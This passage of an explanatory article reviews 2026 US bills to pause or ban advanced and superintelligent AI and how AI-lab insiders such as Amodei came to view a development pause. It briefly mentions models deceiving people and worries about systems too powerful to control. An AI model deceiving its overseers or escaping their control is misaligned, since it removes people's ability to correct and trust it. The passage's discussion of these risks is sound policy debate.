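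The bill's conditions are also much harder to meet than the letter's. Before its pause could end, Congress would have to pass laws under which the government approves AI products for safety, workers share in the gains, and new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or lack union jobs. A developer could prove that its next model was perfectly safe and still be unable to build because of the price of electricity. Critics complained in 2023 that FLI's mixture of worries made it unclear when the pause should end, and the bill makes that mixture part of the conditions for ending its own pause.

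In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a second bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

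*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, needs a better definition of superintelligence. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas FLI had meant AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill would permanently ban a product already on sale, although Casar presented the bill as a measure against systems too powerful to control.

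The case for the bill also rested on the companies' own promises to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and claimed that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honor their words. This was unfair to at least OpenAI, which had announced a pause in some of its training sixteen days earlier. Sanders could have made a stronger point about Anthropic, because the company had withdrawn the pledge he quoted.

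| Proposal | What it would stop | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) | Building and upgrading AI data centers | In committee since March (Senate) and June (House) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI development, until there are rules | Unveiled on 23 September, without a bill number |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Individual models that a regulator finds dangerous | New or revised versions under discussion in early December |

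LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records no action on the first proposal after its referral to committee. The second is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

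By December the serious discussion had moved to the three bills in the last row. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described them as the only serious frontier AI bills under consideration. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The bills are close to the agency David Manheim proposed in 2023, but he wanted development to wait until the agency was ready, and none of the bills would impose a general pause.

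### Whether the insiders came round

In the passage that FLI quoted in 2023, OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need to limit the growth of computing power. When OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, it wrote that "at some point in the future" the world would need to pace AI. Its stated position had barely changed in three years, but it stopped some of its own training that summer.

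In September, Amodei still held that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. He argued that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which seems to conflict with his support in September for a pause agreed between governments. He may have meant two different kinds of pause, because one of his reasons for opposing a pause was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a verified worldwide pause would remove that reason. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply.

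His argument about 2023 is reasonable for alignment experiments, though some researchers at the time told Scott Alexander that they had plenty to do with GPT-4. It is much weaker for the other measures FLI's letter requested, which included outside audits, new regulators and the tracking of computing power. Three years later Amodei signed a statement saying that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. People could have started building those tools in 2023 without experimenting on a more capable model. They could also have done so without a pause, so this supports the letter's other measures more than the pause itself.

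Most insiders who signed in 2026 agreed with FLI that competition was pushing companies to build systems faster than anyone could control them. They also accepted part of FLI's proposed solution: they wanted outside verification and agreed that no company should have to slow down alone. They did not accept that training should stop until developers could show it was safe to continue.

A few went further. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who signed "Pacing the Frontier", endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in September and said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. Jacob Coxon, who signed in July as an Anthropic employee, had resigned by mid-September, accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".
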